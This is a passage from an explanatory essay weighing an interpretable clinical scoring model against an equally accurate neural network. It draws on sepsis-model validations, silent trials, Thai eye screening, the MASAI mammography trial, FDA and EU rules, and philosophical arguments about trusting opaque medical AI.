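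The nomogram from the neural network had 20 curves and 10 grids. At three minutes per term, as in the Münster review, doctors could read it in an hour and a half. The researchers required each nomogram to keep at least 90% of its original model's AUC above 0.5, with enough confidence to rule out a larger loss. All five full nomograms met this standard, but none of their five shortened versions did. After the researchers refitted the curves in the shortened versions to patients' outcomes, two of the five passed. The neural network's 10-curve version still failed, because its estimate was uncertain rather than because it showed a clear loss.

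The original models were not very accurate, with AUCs between 0.619 and 0.646, so there was little performance to lose. The 90% rule would allow a bigger loss from a better network. For an original with an AUC of 0.646, the nomogram's AUC could be 0.015 lower, but for one with an AUC of 0.95 it could be 0.045 lower. Additive models trained directly on the patient data did as well as the best of the originals, with AUCs of 0.645 and 0.647, so a hospital starting from scratch might not need the network.

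The nomogram also leaves out any effect in the network that depends on three or more features together, and any that didn't help predict the outcomes. The network may still contain harmful patterns of either kind. A doctor who approves the nomogram therefore hasn't checked the network, and the hospital would have to use the nomogram to benefit from her check. The method works only on tables of data, so it can't translate a network that reads X-rays.

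### What reading finds and what testing finds

Reading a model and testing it reveal different faults. In the transplant study, every model ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, with an AUC lower by 0.030 to 0.069. Race was not among the 22 features in the newly trained models, so a doctor could have read every curve in their nomograms without noticing the gap. The researchers found it by calculating the results for each group separately.

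| Fault | Reading a short table | Stress-testing a network |
|---|---|---|
| An unsuspected item, such as a point for a portable X-ray | The item is visible, though the doctor may find an excuse for it. | Engineers find it only if someone thinks of testing the machine type. |
| Poor accuracy for a group that is not an input | Nothing in the table shows it. | Separate results show it if the records identify the group. |
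| A new camera that changes the measurements | The table doesn't show how the measurements will change. | Images from the new camera can show it. |
| A rare form of the disease with none of the usual signs | The doctor must think of it herself. | Someone must identify enough of these patients. |

The second column depends on the table being short and its inputs being meaningful. The 2HELPS2B score has six yes-or-no items, so there are 64 combinations of answers, and a neurologist could look at the predicted risk for each in an afternoon. Nobody could do this for a network that takes six million numbers from a raw EEG, so engineers have to choose which cases to try.

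A well-tested network can still have more evidence behind it than a readable model that a doctor has only looked through. If the hospital fears a particular failure, such as a drop in accuracy with the new scanner, it would learn more from testing the network on 1,000 patients scanned with that machine than from any amount of reading. The network can match the checked model if its tests catch as large a share of dangerous flaws as the doctor does, without rejecting sound models more often.

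It is harder for the network to match a readable model that has been both reviewed by a doctor and tested, and the hospital can run nearly all the same tests on the scoring table. Suppose the tests are as reliable as the second doctor in the earlier example, and their mistakes are independent of the first doctor's. A table that passes both checks then has a 12% chance of being flawed, while a network that passes only the tests has a 19% chance. For the network's chance to fall to 12%, its tests would have to catch about 72% of flawed networks instead of half.

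Better tests could do that, but they would take much more than four hours of two doctors' time. The hospital would need doctors to suggest likely failures, engineers to build the tests, and hundreds of patients from each group that worried them. It would also need the manufacturer's permission to run altered records through the network, and would have to repeat the tests after every update. A large hospital group could share the costs among many sites, while a single hospital might afford only the few tests it considered most urgent.

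## What clinical evidence would decide between the two?

A doctor's review and a set of stress tests can give the hospital reasons to expect that a model will be safe. To find out what it does for patients, researchers take it through further stages, which come closer to ordinary care than the held-out test:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Researchers run the finished model on records from another place or period. | Dependence on one hospital's patients, equipment or habits |
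| Silent running | The model makes predictions about current patients, but doctors don't see them. | Inputs that arrive late, in a different format or not at all |
| Prospective study in use | Staff use the predictions while researchers observe and measure. | Practical failures, such as unusable images |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' doctors use the model. | Effects on patients' health |
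| Monitoring | The hospital keeps counting errors and harms after adopting the model. | Gradual changes and rare harms |

The hospital could take both of its models through any of these stages, and they might well stop being tied.

### A simple formula that failed

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

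In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. At the cut-off they studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

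Even a correct alert is useless if the doctor is already treating the infection. Wong and colleagues therefore counted the sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. They found 183, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The mix of patients also matters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

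These scores came from a logistic regression, which a doctor can in principle read. But Epic kept the formula secret, so the model was as opaque to hospitals as a deep network. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so its sepsis predictions could partly reflect what doctors already suspected. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this as one possible reason for the model's poor performance.

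A doctor who saw the list of inputs might well have objected to including antibiotics as an input. She would have been less likely to notice the problem with the billing codes, because they determined the labels and did not appear in the formula. The case is a good argument for disclosure and external validation, but not for trusting simple models, since this model was simple.

### The opaque replacement

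In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and so is opaque in form as well. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new model did better at every site and cut-off.

This doesn't show that opaque models predict sepsis better than readable ones, because Epic had also corrected earlier flaws in its method and each site had adjusted the new model to its own past patients. A regression with the same changes might have improved as much.

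The results also varied a lot between sites. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
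| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a standard blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. So validating a model at one other hospital wouldn't be enough to predict how it will do at a third hospital.

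The figures also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. The model scores each patient many times, and researchers usually judge it by the patient's highest score before sepsis begins. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated an AUC of 0.86 this way on 31,951 hospital stays, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, and the lower figure matters more to a nurse who has to respond to each alarm.

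This kind of evidence changes practice slowly. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Running both models silently

External validation uses records that someone has already collected and cleaned. In silent running, the model runs on whatever data is available during care, while doctors treat the patients without seeing its predictions.

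*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is the cause of an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in the original test and 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of data from the silent trial.

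Other models have lost much less. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for connecting models to live patient records, reports a silent trial of 12 models. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on old records, possibly because some information in the hospital's database was not yet available when the models needed it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles 2021) examined a model that predicts which patients will catch an infection in hospital. Its AUC was 0.767 on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021, slightly lower than the year before. Most of the drop came from how software extracted and processed the live data. Changes in patients and treatment contributed less, even though the period fell within the COVID-19 pandemic.

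A doctor can't tell from reading a model whether its inputs will be available in time. A scoring table that gives a point for high creatinine looks the same whether the laboratory result arrives within the hour or the next morning. But a short table has fewer inputs that can go missing, and staff can see which one is absent.

Silent running also shows how common the disease is among the patients who will get predictions. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports on networks that read chest X-rays. In the test set, 20.3% of the X-rays belonged to patients who got worse within four days, compared with 10.1% during silent running.

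A similar change would affect both of the hospital's models. Each had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of about 97% in the test, where 200 of the 2,000 patients were ill, so 75% of the patients it flagged were ill. If only 100 of the next 2,000 are ill, each model will flag 75 of them and about 53 healthy patients, so only 59% of the patients it flags will be ill. Its error rate will still fall, from 5% to 3.9%.

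Silent running is especially useful for choosing between two models because both can make predictions about the same patients at no risk to anyone. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test the two sepsis models this way, but the hospitals already depended on them for care. A hospital that uses neither model yet doesn't have this problem. If its models disagree on 7% of patients, as in the earlier example, doctors can follow up those 140 of every 2,000 to find out which model was right.

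### Eye screening in Thailand

A model that works well in a silent trial can still fail when staff try to use it. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take 10 weeks to reply. Google Health's deep network could in principle give an answer within 10 minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

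*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, in MIT Technology Review, reports that the developers designed the system to reject poor images so that it would answer only when it was likely to be accurate. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours. When the system worked, though, it could help a lot. Beede called one nurse, who had already screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable" with it.

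A test error can easily leave out the images a network rejected. Suppose a network gives no answer for 400 of 2,000 patients and a wrong answer for 80 of the other 1,600. Its error is 5% among the patients it classified, but 24% of all the patients got a wrong answer or none.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger Thai study, used a network to screen 7,651 patients in the national programme, with a specialist checking every image as a precaution. The network detected sight-threatening eye disease with an accuracy of 94.7%. Researchers cannot tell from this figure or from the interviews with nurses whether patients kept more of their sight than they would have without the network. They need a comparison group to find that out.

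### A trial of breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an opaque AI system selected which mammograms two radiologists would read and which only one would read, and helped the radiologists look for cancer.

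The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI (a ratio above 1.20), and it narrowly did so. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

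The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it. If all 80 or so extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 80 fewer interval cancers, but it had only about 11 fewer. Chance may account for some of the difference, but many of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly, and some might never have caused harm.

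MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a test error because it measured what happened to women, which didn't require anyone to understand how the network worked. However, the trial tested one system, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The hospital therefore couldn't use MASAI as evidence for another network, or for this one working without a radiologist. The American Journal of Managed Care adds that the trial took place in one country and covered one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

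### Testing one model against the other

The MASAI trial compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists alone. The hospital would learn more from a trial comparing doctors who use its interpretable model with doctors who use its network. Rudin advocates interpretable models, but she and her colleagues argue in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan et al., 2021) that both interpretable and black-box models need randomised trials, because promising treatments can turn out to do more harm than good.

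Embryo selection shows why a good test result is not enough. One network had an AUC of 0.93, but most of the embryos in its data were so poor that staff would have discarded them anyway. Clinics need help choosing among embryos that all look healthy, which is much harder.

Comparisons on old records can't replace a trial either. When Aslam and colleagues compared their regression with a deep network, which model did better depended on the test. The network was slightly ahead (AUC 0.712 against 0.705) in cross-validation, where engineers repeatedly train a model on part of the training data and test it on the rest, but it did worse than the regression on the held-out patients.

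Afnan and colleagues explain that a randomised trial is ethical only under equipoise, when nobody has good reason to believe that one option is significantly better. Two models with equal test errors seem to meet this condition, but a doctor might reasonably refuse to enrol her patients if she has removed a dangerous item from the scoring table and suspects that the network still relies on it. The hospital should test that suspicion before starting a trial.

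The trial would have to be large, because two models can affect patients differently only if they lead doctors to different decisions. Suppose the models disagree on 7% of patients, and that 10% of these patients come to harm if doctors follow the better model and 20% if they follow the worse one. If 5% of all patients come to harm when doctors use the better model, 5.7% would come to harm with the worse one. The trial would need about 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

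A cheaper design would be to run both models on everyone and randomise only the patients on whom they disagree. The trial would then compare rates of 10% and 20%, which would take about 400 such patients. The hospital would have to screen about 5,600 people to find them.

The smaller trial leaves out any effect of being able to read the model. Doctors might respond differently to a scoring table and a network even when both give the same prediction. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, people who could see the formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. To measure such an effect in patients, the hospital would have to run the larger trial, which includes patients on whom the models agree.

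### Rare harms

Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss a harm that affects few people. Suppose the hospital uses a model on n patients from a particular group and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that the hospital can't exclude with 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

When f is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs to observe 3,000 patients from the group with no failures. If there is one failure, it needs about 4,700 patients.

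These patients must all belong to the group in question. If the group makes up 2% of all patients, like the 40 people with a collapsed lung and no chest tube in the earlier example, the hospital would have to use the model on 150,000 patients to find 3,000 from the group. Nearly 53,000 women had AI-supported screening in MASAI, so a 2% group would have about 1,060 members, enough to exclude only a failure rate above about 1 in 350.

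A check before use can therefore be worth most when the harm is rare. In an earlier example, a doctor who caught half of the flawed models and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound ones lowered the chance of a flaw from 30% to 19%. Experience with patients can do the same, if a flawed model harms a share f of the group and a sound model harms none of them. The number of patients without a failure that provides as much reassurance as the doctor's approval is the n for which

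(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.5 / 0.9

The right-hand side is the share of flawed models she passes divided by the share of sound models she passes. The answer depends heavily on how rare the harm is:

| Harm in the group if the model is flawed | Patients from the group needed | Patients needed overall if the group is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 12 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 588 | 29,400 |

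A few weeks of careful observation might replace the doctor's review if the flaw harms 1 patient in 20. But if it harms only 1 in 1,000, the hospital could learn as much from her review as from years of experience, and it would learn this before anyone is hurt.

This assumes the doctor catches flaws that affect few patients as often as other flaws, and she may not. The Münster reviewers removed a term only if its problem affected many patients. A stress test on the right group of patients could provide similar reassurance about the network.

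### After the hospital has chosen

Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the model, so it can eventually include enough patients to reveal rare harms. But treatment prompted by the model's warnings makes its errors harder to count. Suppose 100 patients are about to become seriously ill, the model flags 75 of them, and prompt treatment keeps 30 of those well. The records will then contain 70 ill patients, 45 of them flagged. The model's sensitivity will appear to be 64% instead of 75%, and the 30 patients who stayed well will look like false alarms.

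The model can also appear better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, sepsis was defined in part by a doctor having ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a case of sepsis that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues found that the hospitals did not record more sepsis after introducing the new model, which is some reassurance.

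Some harms are hard to recognise in any single patient. Afnan and colleagues point out that male and female embryos develop slightly differently, so a network that selects embryos might favour one sex without anyone intending it. If the network raised the share of boys by two percentage points, a clinic would need about 4,900 births to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Afnan and colleagues argue that an interpretable model could reveal such a preference much sooner, because staff could see which features raise an embryo's score. Staff would still have to know that those features differ between the sexes.

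### What do regulators require?

Around the time of the Thai study, MIT Technology Review noted that US and European standards for approving medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require evidence that patients benefit. The United States does not generally require interpretability either, but interpretability can affect whether software counts as a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its position in non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under American law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

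- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or the electrical activity of the heart.
- It works with medical information of the kind that doctors discuss, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports a professional's judgement and doesn't replace it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

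A network that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however well anyone can explain it. A scoring table that uses findings from a radiologist's report could meet all four. For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general method, the data and the validation results, along with relevant information about the individual patient. This is less strict than requiring an interpretable model, and the method can be machine learning. The FDA also says that it helps if professionals can understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is easier with a scoring table.

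Software that doctors can interpret is still regulated as a medical device if it informs urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry has no time to review the basis for the advice and is more prone to automation bias. Software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation, but software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours can't. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alarm would probably be a device even if every doctor could read its formula.

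These rules could leave the hospital with less outside evidence about its interpretable model than about its network. If the scoring table is not a device, its makers can sell it without the FDA's permission, and the hospital may be the first to check its accuracy independently.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which include much medical software. Makers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and ensure that people can oversee them. The Act does not require that a person be able to read the whole calculation, so a well-documented neural network could comply.

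*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a paper about a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model is a regression or uses machine learning. This helps a hospital judge the evidence for either model, but a reporting standard can't settle which kind to use. PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging how far readers can trust such studies. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. They are grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Interpretability is not one of the headings, but the questions about predictors and outcomes cover the sepsis model's use of antibiotics and its billing codes, which had caused concern.

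## Is proven reliability enough without understanding?

Suppose the network passed external validation, a silent trial and a randomised trial, but nobody could explain how it reached its answers. Some philosophers think doctors would have good enough reason to trust it. Others think understanding would still matter, because doctors have to act on the answers and explain their decisions to patients. Most of this debate concerns a choice between a more accurate opaque model and a less accurate interpretable one, so some of the arguments change when the two models have the same test error.

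### Medicines that nobody understood

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for judging medical models by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue against London but list further examples from other writers, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

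Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this as an argument from consistency. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so explanations of why a treatment works are often missing or wrong.
2. Medicine copes with this by testing treatments, preferably in randomised trials that measure what happens to patients.
3. A diagnostic model is another medical intervention, so it should have to meet the same standard as a drug.
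4. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so whoever chooses it must show that patients gain something in return.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when it brings no such gain. The public may share his priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields.

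When the hospital's two models have the same test error, the fourth step does not support choosing the network. Choosing the scoring table sacrifices no measured accuracy. The true errors may differ slightly, but either model could be the better one. If the doctor's review removed even one dangerous item from the table, patients benefit with no known downside.

London would also want more evidence than a test error. Grote credits him with insisting that researchers measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as years of healthy life. Neither of the hospital's models has yet been proven reliable by that standard.

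### The surgeon who can't explain

A thought experiment by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes London's position look like common sense. In the scenario, which *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes, you have cancer and must choose between an opaque AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. Hinton asks whether you would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

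Most people would probably say no, but the question leaves out the option that matters to the hospital, a machine that people can understand and that cures just as many patients. It also gives the opaque surgeon a cure rate 10 percentage points higher and assumes that both rates will hold for you. If both surgeons cured 90% of patients, few people would choose one because it couldn't explain anything.

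The data scientist Vicki Boykis replied with a joke version in which both surgeons are opaque AI systems with an 80% cure rate, but one runs on outdated machine-learning software and the other on spreadsheet look-ups. The difference in software would matter to a hospital, because a cure rate measured last year doesn't show whether anyone can keep the software working next year.

According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. The hospital already has an interpretable model with the same test error, so her rule would rule out the network. But someone who sees no value in understanding a model has no reason to accept the rule.

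### Is a model like a drug?

Grote doubts that evidence about a model carries over to new patients as well as evidence about a drug does. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network's inputs change with the camera, the lighting and the way staff label data. Grote warns that a network can perform worse even at another hospital in the same city. A randomised trial of a model may therefore need repeating in places where a drug trial would not.

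This weakens the third step of London's argument, but it applies to scoring tables too, since a laboratory can change how it measures creatinine. Grote thinks deep networks are especially vulnerable because they use so many inputs. That is plausible, but simple models can be vulnerable too, as the logistic regression in the COVID-19 experiments showed.

The comparison with aspirin also fails because, for most of aspirin's history, no one had an equally good painkiller whose mechanism was known. The hospital's choice is more like one between two drugs that did equally well in a trial, when doctors know how the body clears only one of them. If the kidneys clear that drug, a doctor can lower the dose for a patient with kidney failure even if the trial included no such patients, whereas she would have to guess the right dose of the other drug.

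A scoring table can help in the same way. The antibiotic trimethoprim can raise a patient's creatinine without harming the kidneys. A doctor who sees that the table gives a point for high creatinine can expect it to overestimate the risk for patients on trimethoprim. The network may make the same mistake, but nobody would know unless they thought to test it on these patients.

Reasoning from mechanisms can also go badly wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that women survived just as long after smaller operations. So a doctor's reasoning about the table is a good source of hypotheses, but the hospital should check them against patients' outcomes.

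Yoon and colleagues discuss a related defence of opaque models, the claim that knowing the limits of a dataset matters more than being able to interpret the model. For instance, a hospital that understood the limits of the pneumonia records would have used neither the network nor the rules to send people home. Yoon and colleagues answer that people may notice a limit of the data only after seeing what a model learned from it, as happened with asthma.

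### Trusting a process nobody can follow

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque models with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable system, even if they can't follow the calculation.

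They use four kinds of evidence to judge whether a system is reliable, and suggest transparency as a possible fifth. The hospital's two models compare as follows:

| Evidence of reliability | Interpretable model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation (comparison with known answers and real data) | 5% test error | 5% test error |
| Robustness analysis (whether results depend on quirks of the model) | None yet | None yet |
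| A history of successful or unsuccessful use | None yet | None yet |
| Expert knowledge | A doctor's review | None |
| Transparency | Yes | No |

Even Durán and Jongsma's theory, which was designed to justify trust in opaque systems, favours the checked model when test errors are equal. It can't show by how much, because they don't assign weights to the different kinds of evidence. Grote objects that the theory's conditions are too vague to apply and that its formal definition of reliability is too weak. The definition compares a reliable system with an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable. A hospital would need to set a minimum accuracy and decide which stress tests a model must pass.

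Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. Suppose engineers explain an opaque algorithm A with a second algorithm P, which produces a heat map or a decision tree. To trust the explanation, a doctor must believe that P describes A correctly. But she can't fully follow P either, so she needs a reason to trust it. A third algorithm that explained P would have the same problem.

This is a strong argument against relying on post hoc explanations, but a six-item scoring table doesn't need a second algorithm because the doctor can add up the points herself. Durán and Jongsma also ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. It might if the interpretable models were much worse, but here the two models have the same test error.

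Durán and Jongsma's theory was controversial among other philosophers. Their *Response to our reviewers* lists the theory's merits as an alternative to transparency as one of the most common concerns.

### From a reliable answer to a decision

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. The data can support either decision. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing a result and being justified in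 acting on it.

A readable model can't settle whether to give a baby an antibiotic, because no scoring table can determine how bad the side effects are compared with a delay in treatment. It can still help the doctor decide. If she sees that the baby's high score depends on a single temperature reading, she can take the temperature again first. With an opaque network, she might not know which measurement to repeat.

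### Accurate advice that doctors ignore

Hatherley and colleagues accept that less accurate models carry risks, but they think London overlooks the people who use the models. A model helps patients only if doctors respond well to its output. Suppose a network detects 160 of 200 ill patients and doctors act on 60% of its warnings, so 96 patients are treated. If a scoring table detects only 150 but doctors act on 80% of its warnings, 120 are treated, so the less accurate model helps more people.

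The figures are invented, but doctors do sometimes ignore good advice from a computer. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. According to Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common when users are experts in the field, when they have seen the system make even a small mistake, and when the system seems opaque. They add that developers would have a reason to build interpretable models even if doctors' preference for them were only a prejudice, since a model that doctors refuse to use can't help anyone.

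Accuracy may also matter less to some users than London assumes. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some participants wanted a pathology AI system to be as accurate as possible, but others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which a pathologist would then examine anyway.

When two models have the same test error, even a small difference in how well doctors use them could decide which is better, but that difference might not favour the interpretable model. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the formula sometimes made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues themselves say it will often be uncertain in advance which model would help patients more. The hospital should therefore observe how its own doctors use both models.

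### How much of the model must be readable?

Grote distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. In the strong kind, the whole model is simple, like a short regression or decision tree. In the moderate kind, engineers combine a deep network with parts that people can follow. The mammogram network built by Barnett and colleagues is of the moderate kind. It compares the edge of a lump with stored examples. Grote reports that its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91.

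Another of his examples is the BagNet, a type of image network that divides a picture into small patches, scores each patch separately, and adds up the scores. People can see exactly how much each patch contributed, but not why the network gave it that score. A BagNet came close to the accuracy of leading networks on a standard collection of everyday photographs.

Grote thinks strong interpretability may be unrealistic when deep networks perform exceptionally well, so he puts more hope in moderate interpretability. His doubt doesn't apply to this comparison, because the hospital's scoring table is strongly interpretable and already matches the network's test error. It would apply if the hospital later wanted a single model that started from raw scans.

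When accuracy and interpretability do conflict, Grote sees the choice as partly a value judgement. The choice may be between a model that performs brilliantly in some conditions but fails disastrously in others and a less impressive one that people understand and that performs steadily across hospitals. He prefers the second for medicine because mistakes there are so harmful. But he says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in other settings, so the hospital can't assume that its scoring table is the steadier model.

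### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. In one version, the doctor can't interpret the model at all. In the other, she fully understands its faulty reasoning and follows it anyway. They argue that the doctor is more to blame in the second version, and that the model's developers and validators bear relatively more of the blame in the first.

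Doctors who can read a model can catch some of its mistakes, and therefore have a duty to try. A doctor who wanted to avoid blame might prefer the network, but that would be a poor reason for the hospital to choose it, since patients are safer if someone can notice a mistake.

Durán and Jongsma argue that someone can still be responsible when a model is opaque. Few doctors could fully explain how an MRI scanner works, but they are responsible for how they use one because they understand enough about what it is for and how to operate it. Similarly, a doctor could be responsible for using the network on the wrong kind of patient, or for ignoring clear signs that it was mistaken.

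The law can be less clear. Yoon and colleagues describe an American case from 2018 in which a doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that software had recommended. The drugs were unsuitable for the patient, who died. A medical expert blamed the doctor for not using independent judgement. The court first ruled in favour of both the doctor and the software company, partly because it thought the expert knew too little about programming. A later appeal succeeded. The company's secrecy about how its product worked would have made the investigation harder, whether or not the software used AI.

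After a death, investigators could recalculate the patient's score from the table and see which items produced it. They could also check the record of the doctor's review to see whether anyone had raised the problem. With a network, they could rerun the patient's data and then alter the data to see how the prediction changed, if the hospital had kept the exact version of the network it used that day. This might reveal what affected the prediction, but it would take longer and could be inconclusive.

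### What can a patient be told?

Patients rarely need to know how a model calculates its output. Grote thinks technical explanations would burden them, and that they should learn from a consent form or the doctor how well the model works in general. The hospital could do this equally well with either model, for example by telling patients that it missed a quarter of the ill patients in its test and that a quarter of the people it flagged were healthy.

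Patients also need real choices. A system that ranks treatments only by how long people survive could fail a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma point out that the missing options would cause this failure, not the opacity. A readable table that recommended a single treatment would have the same fault, and an opaque network could avoid it by listing several treatments with their risks. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, worries more broadly that machine learning will harm trust, empathy and communication between doctors and patients. Much of that worry would apply to both of the hospital's models, since engineers trained both on data.

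The scoring table has a clearer advantage when a patient wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a man scores 0 on the 2HELPS2B seizure table, and the hospital plans to stop monitoring him. His sister sees "a previous seizure" on the list and remembers that he had one as a child. Adding it raises his score to 1 and his estimated risk from below 5% to about 12%. If a network had used the same records, staff could have corrected them and run it again, but his sister might never have known that the childhood seizure mattered.

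Patients can also challenge a rule in an interpretable model. If its table gave fewer points to people with asthma, a patient group could object and ask for the evidence. To challenge a neural network, the group would have to show from many patients' results that the network treated people with asthma differently, and the hospital would have to give the group access to the network or the data.

### Reasons to choose the network anyway

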